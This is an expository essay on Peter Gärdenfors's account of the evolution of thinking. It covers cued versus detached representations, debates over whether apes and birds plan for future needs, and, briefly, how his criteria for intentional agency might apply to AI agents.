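# Peter Gärdenfors on the evolution of thinking and what it takes to have a mind

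## What does Gärdenfors mean by thinking and an inner world?

Peter Gärdenfors (born 1949) is a Swedish philosopher and professor of cognitive science at Lund University. Much of his work concerns how people revise their beliefs, form concepts and attach meanings to words, and from the early 1990s he also wrote about how the ability to think evolved. His popular book on that subject appeared in Swedish as *Hur Homo blev sapiens* (2000), in English as *How Homo became sapiens* (2003) and in Polish as *Jak Homo stał się sapiens* (2010). Its thesis is that evolution has left humans with an unusually rich inner world compared with other animals, and that this sets their thinking apart, according to Strandh (2008) in *Den meningssökande människan*, a review of the book's sequel.

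Gärdenfors uses "thinking" as a collective name for several abilities, including attention, memory, planning, self-consciousness and language. *How Homo became sapiens* discusses them roughly in the order he believes they arose. It starts with sensation and perception, then covers "the world within", reading other people's minds, self-consciousness and language, and ends with writing and science, which put thoughts outside the head. He had already worked out most of the argument in a series of papers, which contain the definitions.

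### From reflex to representation

When a frog sees a fly, it flicks out its tongue. Gärdenfors (1996), in *När tanken lyfter* (roughly, "When thought takes off"), started from this case, where an event in the world leads directly to a response. The link may be inborn or learned. Either way, the frog's sense organs turn light into nerve signals that trigger the movement, and we can explain this without supposing that the frog has an idea of a fly.

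In *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition* (1995), the central paper of the series, Gärdenfors says that a representation arises when the brain adds something to what the senses deliver. When a bird sees an object as food, its eye receives only colours and edges, and its brain adds the conclusion that the object can be swallowed. What the brain adds may be wrong, as in his joke about the hedgehog that says "Pardon me" as it climbs off a scrubbing brush. (An error alone doesn't show that an animal has a representation, since a frog will also snap at a small dark pellet.) He wanted a narrower notion than the ones then in use. One of these counted as a representation anything that lets past experience affect later behaviour, which would include every habit a rat learns.

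His main illustration comes from the ethologist Sverre Sjölander. A snake hunting a mouse uses three senses in turn. It strikes using sight or heat sensors. The bitten mouse usually runs some way before it dies, and the snake tracks it only by smell, following the scent trail even if the mouse dies in full view. The snake then finds the head by touch, so that it can swallow the mouse head first, although it could see or smell the head. The three systems share no information, except that one takes over when another has finished. Gärdenfors concludes that the snake has no unified concept of a mouse, only of a thing to strike, a trail to follow and a shape to feel along.

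A cat tracks a mouse using its eyes, ears, nose, paws and perhaps whiskers together. If the mouse runs behind a curtain, the cat expects it to come out the other side, and it will wait at a mouse-hole even when it can't sense a mouse. The cat has a single representation of the mouse that combines information from all its senses and persists when they no longer detect it. Following Jean Piaget, psychologists call this ability object permanence.

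### Cued and detached representations

Gärdenfors distinguishes two kinds of representation, and the rest of his account depends on this distinction. A *cued* representation stands for something that is present or that the current or a recent situation has brought to mind. A cat that hears crunching in the closet and comes to believe a mouse is inside has a cued representation of a mouse. An animal that sees a signal and responds after a delay also has a cued representation. A *detached* representation can be active when its object is absent and nothing recent has triggered it, like a memory that comes back far from the place where it formed.

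Gärdenfors's standard example is a chimpanzee at a termite hill. It walks away from the hill, breaks a twig off a tree, strips the leaves, walks back and uses the stick to fish for termites. When it walks away, there is no stick yet. Gärdenfors thought it impossible to explain this behaviour unless the chimpanzee has a detached representation of a stick and its use. Detached representations can also stand for things that never exist. For example, a small girl who talks into a banana knows that it is a banana but also sees it as a telephone.

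The *inner world* is all of a subject's detached representations and the relations between them. Gärdenfors called it the "inner environment" in the 1995 papers. It includes places, objects and actions, and also how things behave, which an animal needs to represent to work out what an action would lead to. Brinck and Gärdenfors, in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, added that the system must be coherent and must model the world. The definition does not require the animal to be aware that it has an inner world. In *Speaking About the Inner Environment* (1995), Gärdenfors loosely described the inner world as everything the animal can actively "think" about. He also distinguished mind from consciousness in that paper, because much of what a mind does is unconscious. He suggested, as a bold metaphor, that being conscious is something like perceiving one's inner world.

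Gärdenfors's best evidence about which animals have an inner world comes from the 1930s, when the psychologist Edward Tolman let rats learn a maze and then opened a shorter route to the goal. The rats took the shortcut at once. An animal that had only learned a sequence of turns should have kept making them, so Tolman concluded that they had a mental map of the maze. Gärdenfors turned this into a test for a spatial inner world. An animal passes if it takes shortcuts when someone removes an obstacle, but finding its way by landmarks is not enough.

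His other evidence is weaker. Following Sjölander, he noted that mammals play and reptiles do not, and that only mammals show signs of dreaming. He therefore suggested that the inner world arose with the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, though he called this a "wild guess". Birds are a problem for this idea because they have no mammalian-style neocortex, but he granted in the same paper that their spatial abilities seem to need something like an inner world.

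### Trying things out in the head

To explain why evolution would favour an inner world, Gärdenfors draws on the psychologist Kenneth Craik. Craik wrote in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise. Without such a model, it must rely on trial and error, which is slow and can be fatal. An elk that misjudges a swim across a strait may drown. Gärdenfors also describes someone who wants the berries on a rowan tree and thinks of carrying a stone over to stand on. If the person can imagine that the berries will still be out of reach, they can avoid the wasted effort of moving the stone.

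All this depends on the model being good enough. A monkey that imagines a branch where there is none will soon die, and Gärdenfors argues that in the long run natural selection removes animals whose inner worlds fit the outer one badly.

The book takes its names for the two ways of learning, "Skinnerian beings" and "Popperian beings", from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) imagined a tower with four floors. Darwinian creatures live on the ground floor. Their behaviour is fixed at birth and tested only by natural selection. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try out actions in their own lifetimes and repeat the ones that bring reward. Popperian creatures test actions in an inner environment before risking them. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this "permits our hypotheses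 to die in our stead". Gregorian creatures, named after Richard Gregory, live on the top floor and add tools that others have designed, above all words, to their inner environment. Gärdenfors's chapter on writing and external memory discusses much of the same material as Dennett's account of Gregorian creatures.

Dennett warned that the inner environment cannot be a miniature copy of the world, because a miniature stove in your head would then burn the miniature finger you put on it. Someone has to explain how the information got into the head, what keeps it there and how it favours the better action. The warning also applies to Gärdenfors, because his definition specifies what belongs to an inner world but not how a brain builds one. He acknowledged this ("I have no elaborated theory of representation to present") and referred readers to Christian Balkenius for the mechanisms. Balkenius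 had described in 1995 how detached representations might grow out of reactive behaviour and learning.

Dennett did not mean his tower as a classification of real animals. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett (2018) called its four creatures "cartoons or caricatures" and conceded that he had said too little about how a Skinnerian lineage could become Popperian. He suggested that feelings could explain the transition, since an early Popperian creature might not simulate anything and might simply find that some options already "smell" bad. Rats show an extreme form of this, the Garcia effect, in which a single bad experience puts them off a smell for good. Dennett says such a rat has "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model". It avoids repeated harm from trial and error, as a Popperian creature would, but an experimenter can easily trick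 it. If he is right, the inner world emerged gradually, which fits Gärdenfors's view that specifically human thinking had no sharp beginning.

### The "you" before the "I"

For a social animal, the most important things to model are other animals, because it plans poorly if it ignores what they will do. Gärdenfors derives the next abilities from this need, and each depends on the one before.

An animal can deceive in the full sense only once it treats others as having inner worlds of their own, with beliefs and desires, because deceiving someone means intending them to misread what you do. A partridge that drags a wing as if it were broken leads the fox away from her chicks, but on this view she is not deceiving the fox, since nothing suggests that she represents what it thinks. A better candidate is a gorilla in the field reports that Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne collected. Travelling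 with her group, she noticed a cluster of fruit above the path, sat down without looking at the others and groomed herself until they had passed out of sight. Then she climbed up, ate the fruit and ran to catch up.

In the animal-cognition paper, Gärdenfors called it "strongly debatable" whether anecdotes like the one about the gorilla, without controlled experiments, could show intentional deception in other species. A year later, in the Swedish essay, he thought the best interpretation was that at least the "higher" animals know how others react and use this in their planning. The gorilla's behavior is consistent with both judgments. She may have understood what the others would think if they saw her looking up, or she may have learned that fruit tends to disappear when she stares at it while others are around.

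The remaining steps come from an arms race between deceivers and victims. A clever victim realises that someone may be trying to deceive her, so a cleverer deceiver has to allow for what she thinks of him. At first he needs to see only that her inner world contains him as a body that acts. The next step is small, but Gärdenfors regards it as decisive. The deceiver sees that her inner world also contains him as someone with an inner world of his own. Once he can represent her representation of his inner world, he can leave her out and represent his inner world directly. This is self-consciousness, hence the slogan that an "I" must be preceded by a "you". Chimpanzees and orangutans can recognise themselves in a mirror, but this falls short of self-consciousness because a mirror shows only a body.

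The argument reverses the picture usually credited to Descartes, in which each of us knows our own mind directly and infers other people's by analogy. Gärdenfors supported it with experiments in which young children had trouble with their own earlier false beliefs, and with the psychologist Alison Gopnik's proposal that we construct a theory of mind and then experience our own states through it. In the essay he also cited the philosopher Martin Buber's view that the "I" emerges from a relation to a "you", and Colwyn Trevarthen's view that infants are born with a sense of the other.

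This is good evidence against Descartes but much weaker evidence for Gärdenfors's order. On Gopnik's account, people build their theory from their own behaviour and other people's together, so the "I" and the "you" could well develop at the same time. Similarly, the shortcut shows only one way a creature could come to represent its own inner world, whereas Gärdenfors concluded that self-consciousness "could never" develop any other way. He gave no argument ruling out, for example, an animal that starts to keep track of its own memory because this helps it forage.

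### Signals, symbols and thinking without words

Language comes last in Gärdenfors's account, and he defines it using his distinction between cued and detached representations. A *signal* refers to something the animal represents in a cued way, while a *symbol* refers to a detached representation. Signals are therefore about the present situation, and symbols are about the inner world. In Sjölander's example, a dog can let you know that it is angry, but not that it was angry yesterday. Using symbols, two prisoners in a pitch-dark cell can talk for hours about life on a sunny Pacific island.

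Honeybees are the hard case. A returning bee dances in the hive to indicate where it found nectar. The nectar is far away and the dance has parts that combine, so by some older definitions it counts as language. Gärdenfors (1995), in *Language and the Evolution of Cognition*, classed it as signalling all the same, because no one has ever seen bees dance about a place without having just come from it or being about to go there. They do not reminisce about last week's clover. In that paper he crossed the two kinds of representation with three levels of structure:

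| | Single elements | Elements that combine | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cued representations** | most animal signals | bee dances | no known case |
| **Detached representations** | one-word language | protolanguage | full human language |

Gärdenfors argued that the empty cell is empty because grammar makes a string of words understandable apart from its context, and signals are always used in their context. Without grammar, "Grog hit" could mean that Grog hit someone or that someone hit him. "Protolanguage" is the linguist Derek Bickerton's term for strings of words without grammar, such as those of children under two and of people who share only a pidgin.

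Symbols presuppose an inner world by definition, but Gärdenfors also had a less circular reason for thinking that language evolved late. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that to mean something by an utterance is to intend that the listener recognise your intention to produce some response in them. A speaker must therefore represent the listener's representation of the speaker's own mind. This is the same nesting as in the deception game, and an animal incapable of it could not mean anything in Grice's sense. In *Cooperation and the Evolution of Symbolic Communication*, Gärdenfors (2002) proposed that language was useful because it let people cooperate towards future goals.

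For Gärdenfors, thinking needs no language. A high jumper, for example, runs through the jump in her head without words before she makes it. He calls the feeling that we think in an inner monologue deceptive. We perceive the monologue in our inner world but not what produces it, just as we don't perceive what produces our words when we speak aloud. We also search for words to fit a thought, which would be odd if the thought were already made of words.

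Gärdenfors took the idea of Popperian creatures from Dennett, who is more doubtful about how much such creatures can do without words. Dennett asked his audience to imagine a man climbing a rope with a plastic dustbin over his head. People can do this easily when they hear the sentence. A laboratory chimpanzee knows men, ropes, climbing and dustbins, but Dennett wondered whether it could combine them in its mind's eye unprompted. He and Gärdenfors agree that an animal can rehearse an action in its head without language. They may differ on whether it can imagine a scene it has never encountered. The example of the termite-fishing chimpanzee doesn't resolve this, because fishing sticks are familiar objects in the groups that use them.

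### How firm is the distinction?

Gärdenfors says that he cannot draw a sharp line between cued and detached representations, and that there are degrees of detachment. His own examples show the difficulty. In the animal-cognition paper, the cat at the mouse-hole has a "central" representation of the mouse, and he introduces detached representations only afterwards, with the chimpanzee. In the language paper of the same year, he describes the same cat in almost the same words but says its representation is detached. His classification of apes that have learned signs also shifts. He counts their two-word strings as evidence for protolanguage, which belongs in the detached row of the table, but elsewhere he stresses that Kanzi, a bonobo famous for its use of symbols, mostly makes requests tied to the situation.

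The chimpanzee that fishes for termites is a harder case. A detached representation is by definition one that nothing recent has triggered, but the chimpanzee has just been at a termite hill, much as the bee has just been at the flowers. If a recent visit makes the bee's dance cued, it would seem to make the chimpanzee's thought of a stick cued too. One could reasonably reply that the bee reports a place it has been to, while the chimpanzee has in mind an object that does not yet exist and makes a twig match it. But then the two cases differ in how much the animal itself contributes, which is clearly a matter of degree, and not in whether something recent triggered the representation.

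Gärdenfors treats representations as theoretical terms, like forces in Newtonian mechanics, which scientists introduce to predict and explain what they observe. In a footnote to the 2002 paper, he added that he was not claiming that representations are real entities, and he called the inner world a metaphor, to be judged by whether it is productive. So saying that a rat has an inner world means that we can explain its behavior better by supposing one, and it leaves open whether anything in the rat's brain corresponds to that inner world.

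The comparison with forces sets a high standard, though. Newton's laws let anyone calculate where a planet will be next year, but no known law lets us calculate what the thought of a stick will make a chimpanzee do. Without such a law, it is always possible that an explanation by associative learning, in which the animal links stimuli, actions and rewards without representing a goal, would predict the same behaviour. The maze is the exception, because the two explanations predicted different behaviour there and the rats took the shortcut. But that experiment tests only for mental maps. Testing whether an animal can represent a need it does not yet feel, an ability Gärdenfors at the time credited only to humans, requires a different kind of experiment.

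## Are humans the only animals that plan for future needs?

In 2002 Gärdenfors wrote that humans are the only animals that can deliberately plan for future needs. In 2005 he and his Lund colleague Mathias Osvath based an account of human evolution on that claim. By 2008 Osvath had published experiments that counted against it.

### What counts as planning

In *Oldowan Culture and the Evolution of Anticipatory Cognition* (2005), Osvath and Gärdenfors took their definition of planning from Agneta Gulz's 1991 work at Lund. An organism plans if it represents its starting situation and a goal, and can work out a partially ordered set of its own actions that leads from the first to the second. "Partially ordered" means that some steps must come before others while the rest can come in any order. To make tea, you have to boil the water before you pour it, but you can fetch the cup at any time before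 pouring. The organism must also represent what each action would bring about. Only an animal with an inner world can plan, because its representations of the actions have to be detached. Otherwise its situation would determine what it did next and it would have no choice.

The termite-fishing chimpanzee passes this test, but it wants termites now. Gulz called planning for a present need *immediate planning* and planning for a need not yet felt *anticipatory planning*. People who build a shelter in summer because the winter will be cold are planning anticipatorily. Immediate planning requires only a cued representation of the need, which hunger or fear supplies. Anticipatory planning requires a detached representation of the need, and the planner must also suppress what it currently feels.

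The claim that only humans plan for future needs is called the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, after Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler. In 2005 it was supported mostly by a lack of counterexamples. For example, Sultan, the most gifted of the chimpanzees that Wolfgang Köhler studied in the 1910s, made tools only when he could see the reward.

Osvath and Gärdenfors denied that a squirrel storing nuts for the winter is a counterexample. They argued that the squirrel isn't planning, even in the immediate sense, because it has no representation of the winter or of being hungry then. Its hoarding is innate and stereotyped, and it doesn't adjust to circumstances. This argument depends on the squirrel's hoarding being inflexible, so it would not apply to an animal that changed what it stored, or where, according to what it was going to lack.

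### Stones carried for kilometres

Osvath and Gärdenfors asked why the ability to plan for future needs would have evolved only in humans. They looked to the Oldowan, the earliest clearly identifiable culture of the hominids (our ancestors and their extinct relatives), which consisted largely of making and using crude, sharp-edged stones. Their argument relies on *niche construction*, the idea that organisms, by changing their surroundings, change which traits natural selection favours in their descendants. Beavers do this by building dams, and hominids did it much faster through culture.

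When forests gave way to savannah in Africa, plant food became scarcer. Savannah is about half as productive as tropical forest, but its herbivore production is almost three times as high. Hominids turned to meat, and a sharp stone let them cut up a carcass quickly. But a carcass might lie several kilometres from the nearest suitable stone, and large predators would not leave them time to fetch one. Always carrying a stone would solve this, but it would waste energy and fill a hand that could hold something else, such as an ostrich egg full of water. A hominid that could picture the area it was about to cross could decide whether it would need a stone there. It could also leave stones in places that had none, and keep a used tool for the next carcass. Representing future needs was therefore useful, and hominids who did it could range further and rely more on tools, which made the ability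 even more useful.

There is good evidence that they carried stone. Toolmakers at Lake Turkana had moved it about 1 km by 2.3 million years ago. Finds from Olduvai between 1.7 and 1.85 million years old indicate distances of 2 to 13 km, and at Koobi Fora the distance had reached 15 to 20 km by 1.64 million years ago. Chimpanzees rarely carry a tool more than a few hundred metres. The waste from toolmaking also suggests that toolmakers carried stone. The archaeologist Nicholas Toth made replicas to learn which flakes come off a stone at each stage. He found that some Koobi Fora sites had a high percentage of flakes from the later stages, as if toolmakers had brought in half-worked stones. At one site there that water had not seriously disturbed, only about 15% of the flakes fitted onto others.

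None of this shows what the carriers were thinking, and it isn't clear that the earliest ones carried stone habitually, as hominids seem to have done from about 2 million years ago. Osvath and Gärdenfors concede that each behaviour might have a simpler explanation, but they argue that foresight explains all of them together more coherently. They call reconstructing the evolution of human cognition "a speculative endeavour". They are more confident about what came later. An Acheulean axe, the next major type of stone tool, takes about 45 minutes to make, and around 1.7 million years ago *Homo ergaster/erectus* left Africa for regions with cold seasons. They consider it obvious that these migrants could anticipate needs. But many animals have spread into colder climates without being credited with foresight, so the migration is weaker evidence than Osvath and Gärdenfors suggest.

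Their account of how the Oldowan began is also conjecture. They propose that upright hominids first carried stones to throw, and that the wrist and control needed to throw hard and accurately later made them good at striking flakes. The bonobo Kanzi learned to make usable flakes but lacked some of this precision, partly because African apes have stiff wrists.

### Agreeing on something nobody can see

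The last step is from foresight to language. Animals can jointly defend themselves without first agreeing on anything, because the enemy is in front of them. But the builders of a shared dwelling must all have in mind something that does not exist yet. Signals can't convey it, because they concern what is present. Miming can show someone how to do a thing, but Osvath and Gärdenfors thought that people could cooperate towards truly new goals only with symbols. Cooperation for distant goals thus created a need for symbols, which then made more of that cooperation possible. Brinck and Gärdenfors, in *Co-operation and Communication in Apes and Humans*, had already called such cooperation a major force behind the evolution of language.

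The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested, for example, that the first symbols marked marriage agreements. A nursing mother on the savannah needed someone to bring her meat, and a man who brought it needed assurance that the children were his. Each therefore had reason to want a promise about the other's future behaviour that the rest of the group would enforce. Osvath and Gärdenfors liked the example but knew of no evidence for it. The part about symbols is the most conjectural in their account, because a stone tool can't show directly whether its maker had them.

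### Apes that choose the tool

Gärdenfors's whole account assumed that no living species other than humans can anticipate its future needs. In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call in Leipzig reported an experiment that tested this assumption. According to Scientific American, they taught five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get fruit out of an apparatus. Then they blocked the apparatus and let the apes handle suitable and unsuitable tools before they could reach it again. Both species could select the right tool in advance and keep it overnight, for 14 hours.

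Osvath and Helena Osvath followed in 2008 with a study of two female chimpanzees and a male orangutan at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden. According to Live Science's *Like Humans, Other Apes Plan Ahead*, the apes first learned to extract fruit soup with a hose. The researchers then let them choose between the hose and their favourite fruit, about an hour before the soup was available. The apes chose the hose more often. In another experiment, they chose between an unfamiliar tool that worked like the hose and two useless objects, such as a toy car or a teddy bear. They mostly took the tool and later used it properly. The Osvaths concluded that the apes had imagined using it.

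The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, who had named the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis in 1997, were unconvinced. Their paper *The evolution of foresight* had argued that there was no convincing evidence of mental time travel in other animals. In 2009, with Emma Collier-Baker, they criticised each of the Osvaths' experiments and maintained that only humans can relive past events and imagine future ones. Osvath answered in 2010 that they had overlooked how the experiments served as controls for one another. For instance, a learned liking for the hose could explain why an ape chose the hose over fruit, but not why it chose an unfamiliar tool. This reply is fair, although a learned preference can spread to objects that resemble the rewarded one.

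Neither experiment clearly tests the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. An ape that likes fruit soup presumably wants it both when it picks up the hose and an hour later. Waiting for the soup and resisting the fruit is impressive, but it doesn't require the ape to represent a need it doesn't feel at the time.

### The chimpanzee that stored stones

Santino, the dominant male chimpanzee at Furuvik, may have planned for future needs. Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, report that he began throwing an unusual number of stones at visitors in 1997. Keepers found five piles of stones on the shore of his island, on the side that faced the public. A keeper hid in the mornings and watched him take stones from the moat and pile them up, hours before he threw them. From 1998 he also broke pieces off the island's concrete surface and added them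 to the piles. He was calm when he gathered stones and agitated when he threw them, so he seemed to be preparing for a state he was not yet in.

When Osvath published these observations in 2009, critics pointed out that nobody had recorded how the first piles were made, so Santino might have piled up stones for some other reason and later found them useful. Osvath and Karvonen replied that even if he had, someone would still have to explain why he went on to make projectiles.

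The researchers watched more closely at the start of the 2010 season. On the first day Santino displayed aggressively before each attempt to throw, and each time the guide moved the visitors back. When the group returned about three hours later, he strolled towards them with two pieces of concrete in one hand, stopped to pick an apple out of the water, took a bite and then suddenly threw. The next day, after two more failed attempts, he fetched hay from indoors, put it near the visitors' area and placed projectiles under it. An hour later he was sitting beside the heap when the group came back, and he threw from it without displaying. Over the season the researchers recovered 46 projectiles, 35 of them from under hay or behind logs and a rock. Santino displayed before seven of the eight throws and attempts with visible projectiles, but before none of the eight throws they saw him make from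 hiding places.

Osvath and Karvonen considered the first hay heap the most important observation. Nobody had seen Santino make one before, so he was apparently not repeating something that had worked. They suggest that he recombined memories to imagine a new event. They do not claim that he understood what the visitors thought, since he would only have needed to know that people don't back away from things they can't see.

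Santino hid projectiles only after a group of visitors had come and gone that same day. Under Gärdenfors's definitions, his representation of the visitors was therefore cued, because a recent situation had prompted him, and he may still have been in the mood to throw. The piles he made on quiet mornings before the zoo opened are better evidence of a detached representation, but nobody saw him make them.

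### Could associative learning do it?

Associative learning might explain many of these results without any representation of the future. Dufour and Sterck (2008), in *Chimpanzees fail to plan in an exchange task*, trained chimpanzees to exchange an object with a person for food. The chimpanzees did this readily on the spot, but all failed when they had to collect the object an hour ahead. Three of them did succeed with a tool. Suddendorf and Corballis took the failure as a sign that apes have poor foresight. But it is also a problem for the associative explanation, because if training made an object attractive enough to pick up in advance, these animals should have picked it up.

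In *Great apes can defer exchange*, Osvath and Persson (2013) repeated the experiment with two chimpanzees and two orangutans, which learned to trade a strip of bent metal for a piece of banana. In one version, a person offered the strip on a tray with a rope, a cloth and a wooden rod. Fifteen minutes later, in another place, a different person asked for the strip. The chimpanzee Manda chose the strip in 9 of 13 trials and traded it all nine times. The orangutan Naong chose it in 12 of 13 and traded it in 11. The other orangutan, Dunja, usually chose it too, but never traded it because Naong took it from her.

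Osvath and Persson admit that the apes could have succeeded without planning. An ape could have picked the strip because training had made it attractive, then remembered having the strip when someone later held out a hand. They add that something else must separate their apes from the ones that failed, perhaps long experience of people as reliable trading partners. That may well be true, but apes would also have to learn that people are reliable, so it doesn't count against the associative explanation.

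In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Osvath reported similar results with ravens, which chose and kept a tool for opening a box, or a token to trade for food, over delays of up to 17 hours. Jonathan Redshaw and other critics objected that the birds had already learned to connect these objects with food. In 2018 Johan Lind, a Swedish ethologist, supported this objection by simulating the raven study and Mulcahy and Call's ape study with a computer model that learns only by association. In the model, an object that regularly leads to food acquires a value of its own, so the simulated animal comes to choose it even when the food comes much later. The simulations reproduced the main patterns in both studies. Lind concluded only that these experiments leave open whether ravens and apes learn solely by association.

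An experiment avoids the problem if the animal must judge something it has never encountered. In *Affective forecasting in an orangutan*, an orangutan correctly predicted that lemon juice would taste better sweetened, although it had never tasted the mixes. But the study tested only one orangutan, and it was predicting a taste rather than a need.

Experiments on jays, which belong to the crow family, come closer to testing the hypothesis itself. The review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* describes scrub-jays that stored food mainly in places where they had learned to expect no breakfast. In other experiments, scrub-jays and Eurasian jays appeared to store food for needs that differed from what they wanted at the time. These birds adjust their hoarding to what they will lack, which Osvath and Gärdenfors said the squirrel does not do. However, Canada jays did not show the breakfast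 effect, some of the work has failed to replicate, and critics doubt that it demonstrates human-like foresight.

### Did Gärdenfors change his mind?

In *The Cognitive and Communicative Demands of Cooperation* (2007), Gärdenfors granted, based on Mulcahy and Call's results, that some great apes may be capable of anticipatory planning "at least to some extent". In *Causal Reasoning and Event Cognition as Evolutionary Determinants of Language Structure* (2021), he went further and wrote that the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis can "no longer be upheld". He cited experiments on great apes and noted that corvids, the crow family, seem to have independently evolved the ability to plan for future needs.

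By then he had also changed the definition. In 2005 he said anticipatory planning required a detached representation of one's future *needs*. In 2021 he called it prospective planning and required a detached representation of future *goals*. The new requirement is easier to satisfy, since an ape that takes a hose for soup it can't yet reach plausibly has a future goal, whether or not it represents a need it doesn't currently feel. So his change of mind reflects both new evidence and a looser standard.

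Lund University's *AI lacks common sense*, an article about his 2024 book on AI, gives crows as an example of animals that plan, because they hide food and remember months later where they put it. This is the university's wording, not a quotation from Gärdenfors. It seems to contradict what he wrote about squirrels, but the two are compatible if crows adjust their hoarding the way jays appear to. Remembering where the food is shows memory rather than planning, and it doesn't meet Gulz's criterion. The remark looks more like shorthand than a change in his position.

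### What is left of the evolutionary account?

Osvath and Gärdenfors reasoned that since only humans have anticipatory cognition today, it must have arisen on the human line. They also assumed, following the psychologist Richard Byrne, that complex cognitive traits found in both humans and apes were already present in their common ancestor. If apes do plan for future needs, then by this assumption the common ancestor did too, long before anyone made a stone tool, so the Oldowan can't have created the ability. It could still have strengthened it, because the argument about carcasses applies equally to hominids who already had a little foresight. That would help explain why humans plan so much further ahead than apes do.

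The abilities of ravens and jays provide little evidence about what happened to hominids, because birds could have come to plan by a different route. Osvath and Johansson (2024), in *A short natural history of mental time travels*, place the last common ancestor of birds and mammals about 325 million years ago and argue that the two groups later evolved the capacity for mental simulation independently. But they also trace mental time travel back through a long series of changes, beginning with the mental maps that let fish take novel routes and shortcuts, and reject the idea that it is a separate human invention.

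Gärdenfors came to see cooperation as what sets humans apart. In *The tripod effect* (2012), Gärdenfors, Brinck and Osvath argued that foresight led to symbols only in combination with better cooperation, including the ability to form joint intentions. In 2021 Gärdenfors described planning for future collaboration as "more or less unique to the hominin line". This fits the animal experiments, none of which required two animals to agree on a plan. Archaeology supports it less, because a stone carried 20 km doesn't show that people had agreed to carry it. The only source Gärdenfors could cite for division of labour in the Oldowan was the archaeologist Glynn Isaac, whose account he called speculation. The spears and horse skeletons from Schöningen in Germany, which he cited in a 2015 talk, *Coevolution of Cognition, Cooperation and Communication*, are a better example. He took them as a sign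 that *Homo heidelbergensis* already used some form of symbolic communication, but they are only 300,000 years old, more than a million years younger than the stones at Koobi Fora.

Attributing the apes' success to associative learning, as Lind does, doesn't rescue the original account, because the same explanation works for hominids. If a raven can learn to value a token because it leads to food, a hominid could have learned to value a sharp stone because it led to meat, and would then have carried one without imagining any future need. If carrying tools is only a habit in apes, it can't be treated as a sign of foresight in hominids. Hominids did carry their tools much further, but Osvath and Gärdenfors had already explained this more simply by pointing out that an animal that walks on all fours has little to gain from carrying anything a long way.

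## What must an animal or a computer have to be an intentional agent?

The experiments on apes and jays tested whether an animal can represent a need it does not yet feel. Gärdenfors and Ingar Brinck, a philosopher at Lund, had already discussed this ability in 1999, when they asked what "an organism or possibly a computer" must have to be *intentional*. Philosophers call a subject intentional if it has states that are about things, such as beliefs and desires, and those states explain what it does. Brinck and Gärdenfors thought that subjects could be intentional to different degrees. They described three levels and put the ability to represent needs not yet felt at the top.

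### Three levels

A subject at the lowest level has representations, which an animal that turns towards light by reflex lacks. A chicken that takes a silhouette in the sky for a hawk has a representation, which may be wrong.

A subject at the middle level has an inner world and *indexical self-awareness*, a grasp of where and when it is. The name comes from words such as "I", "here" and "today", which pick out different things depending on who says them and when. Suppose you know that Liz Taylor is due at the dentist at noon on 1 April. This is useless to you unless you also know that you are Liz Taylor and that today is 1 April. You could know her whole biography without realising that it is yours. Likewise, a rat can't plan a route on its mental map without representing its own position on it. It needn't be able to imagine itself elsewhere or wish it were at a junction closer to the food.

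*Detached self-awareness* defines the highest level. A subject that has it can represent itself apart from its present situation, for example in another place, and even with properties it lacks. Brinck and Gärdenfors give the example of someone who expects to lose her job and considers how she would cope. Anticipatory planning requires a special case of this ability, representing one's own future desires. Full self-consciousness connects the two kinds of self-awareness. A person who looks in a mirror can go from "I am sad" and "that tall creature is sad" to "I am that tall, sad creature".

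Small children have the indexical kind before the detached kind. In an experiment by Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder, a child sat at a table with three model mountains and had to draw what a doll on the other side could see. Younger children drew their own view. Conversely, Brinck and Gärdenfors say that a subject with only third-person beliefs about itself would not be self-conscious, since it would be thinking about "Liz Taylor (whoever that is)".

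### Intrinsic or in the eye of the beholder?

Dennett starts from almost the same criterion. He calls a system intentional if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts on them. A chess program qualifies if the best way to predict its moves is to assume that it wants to win. Brinck and Gärdenfors object that this seems to make intentionality depend on the observer, whereas they consider it an intrinsic property of the subject. On their view, two systems could behave alike even though only one is intentional, because only one has an inner world.

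This is hard to reconcile with Gärdenfors's later refusal to claim that representations are real entities, which brings him close to Dennett. To defend the intrinsic view, he would need evidence about the subject's internal states. The behavioural experiments on apes don't provide any, but researchers can read and alter the internal states of many AI systems.

Brinck and Gärdenfors add that representations must be *for* somebody, as a tool is, but they don't mean that a central self inspects them. The inner world is unified because the parts of the brain and the senses work together in a whole organism. A completely passive subject couldn't have an inner world, because it would never impose enough structure on what it senses to perceive separate objects. An agent must also be situated, meaning that it interacts with its surroundings and has beliefs about its place in them.

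It does not need a body, however. They ask us to imagine a severely disabled person who can communicate only through readings of her brain activity. She still interacts with the world, so she can have a point of view. But she presumably acquired that point of view by moving and touching things, so the example shows at most that someone can keep indexical self-awareness without using her body. It doesn't show that something that never had a body, such as a computer, could develop that self-awareness.

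### The dentist's appointment

Brinck and Gärdenfors wrote long before today's language models, so applying their levels to these systems extends their account beyond what they claimed. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue a text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. An AI agent is a language model set up to act over many steps using tools, such as a web browser.

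An agent that kept Liz Taylor's diary couldn't have learned today's date in training, because training ended before the task began. It would have to get the date from its instructions or the computer's clock, then find the appointment and send her a reminder. It would then have connected a general fact to the present moment and acted on it. But an ordinary calendar app does the same by comparing two dates, and nobody thinks it is aware of where or when it is. The dentist example identifies an ability that an agent needs, but having that ability isn't enough to show self-awareness.

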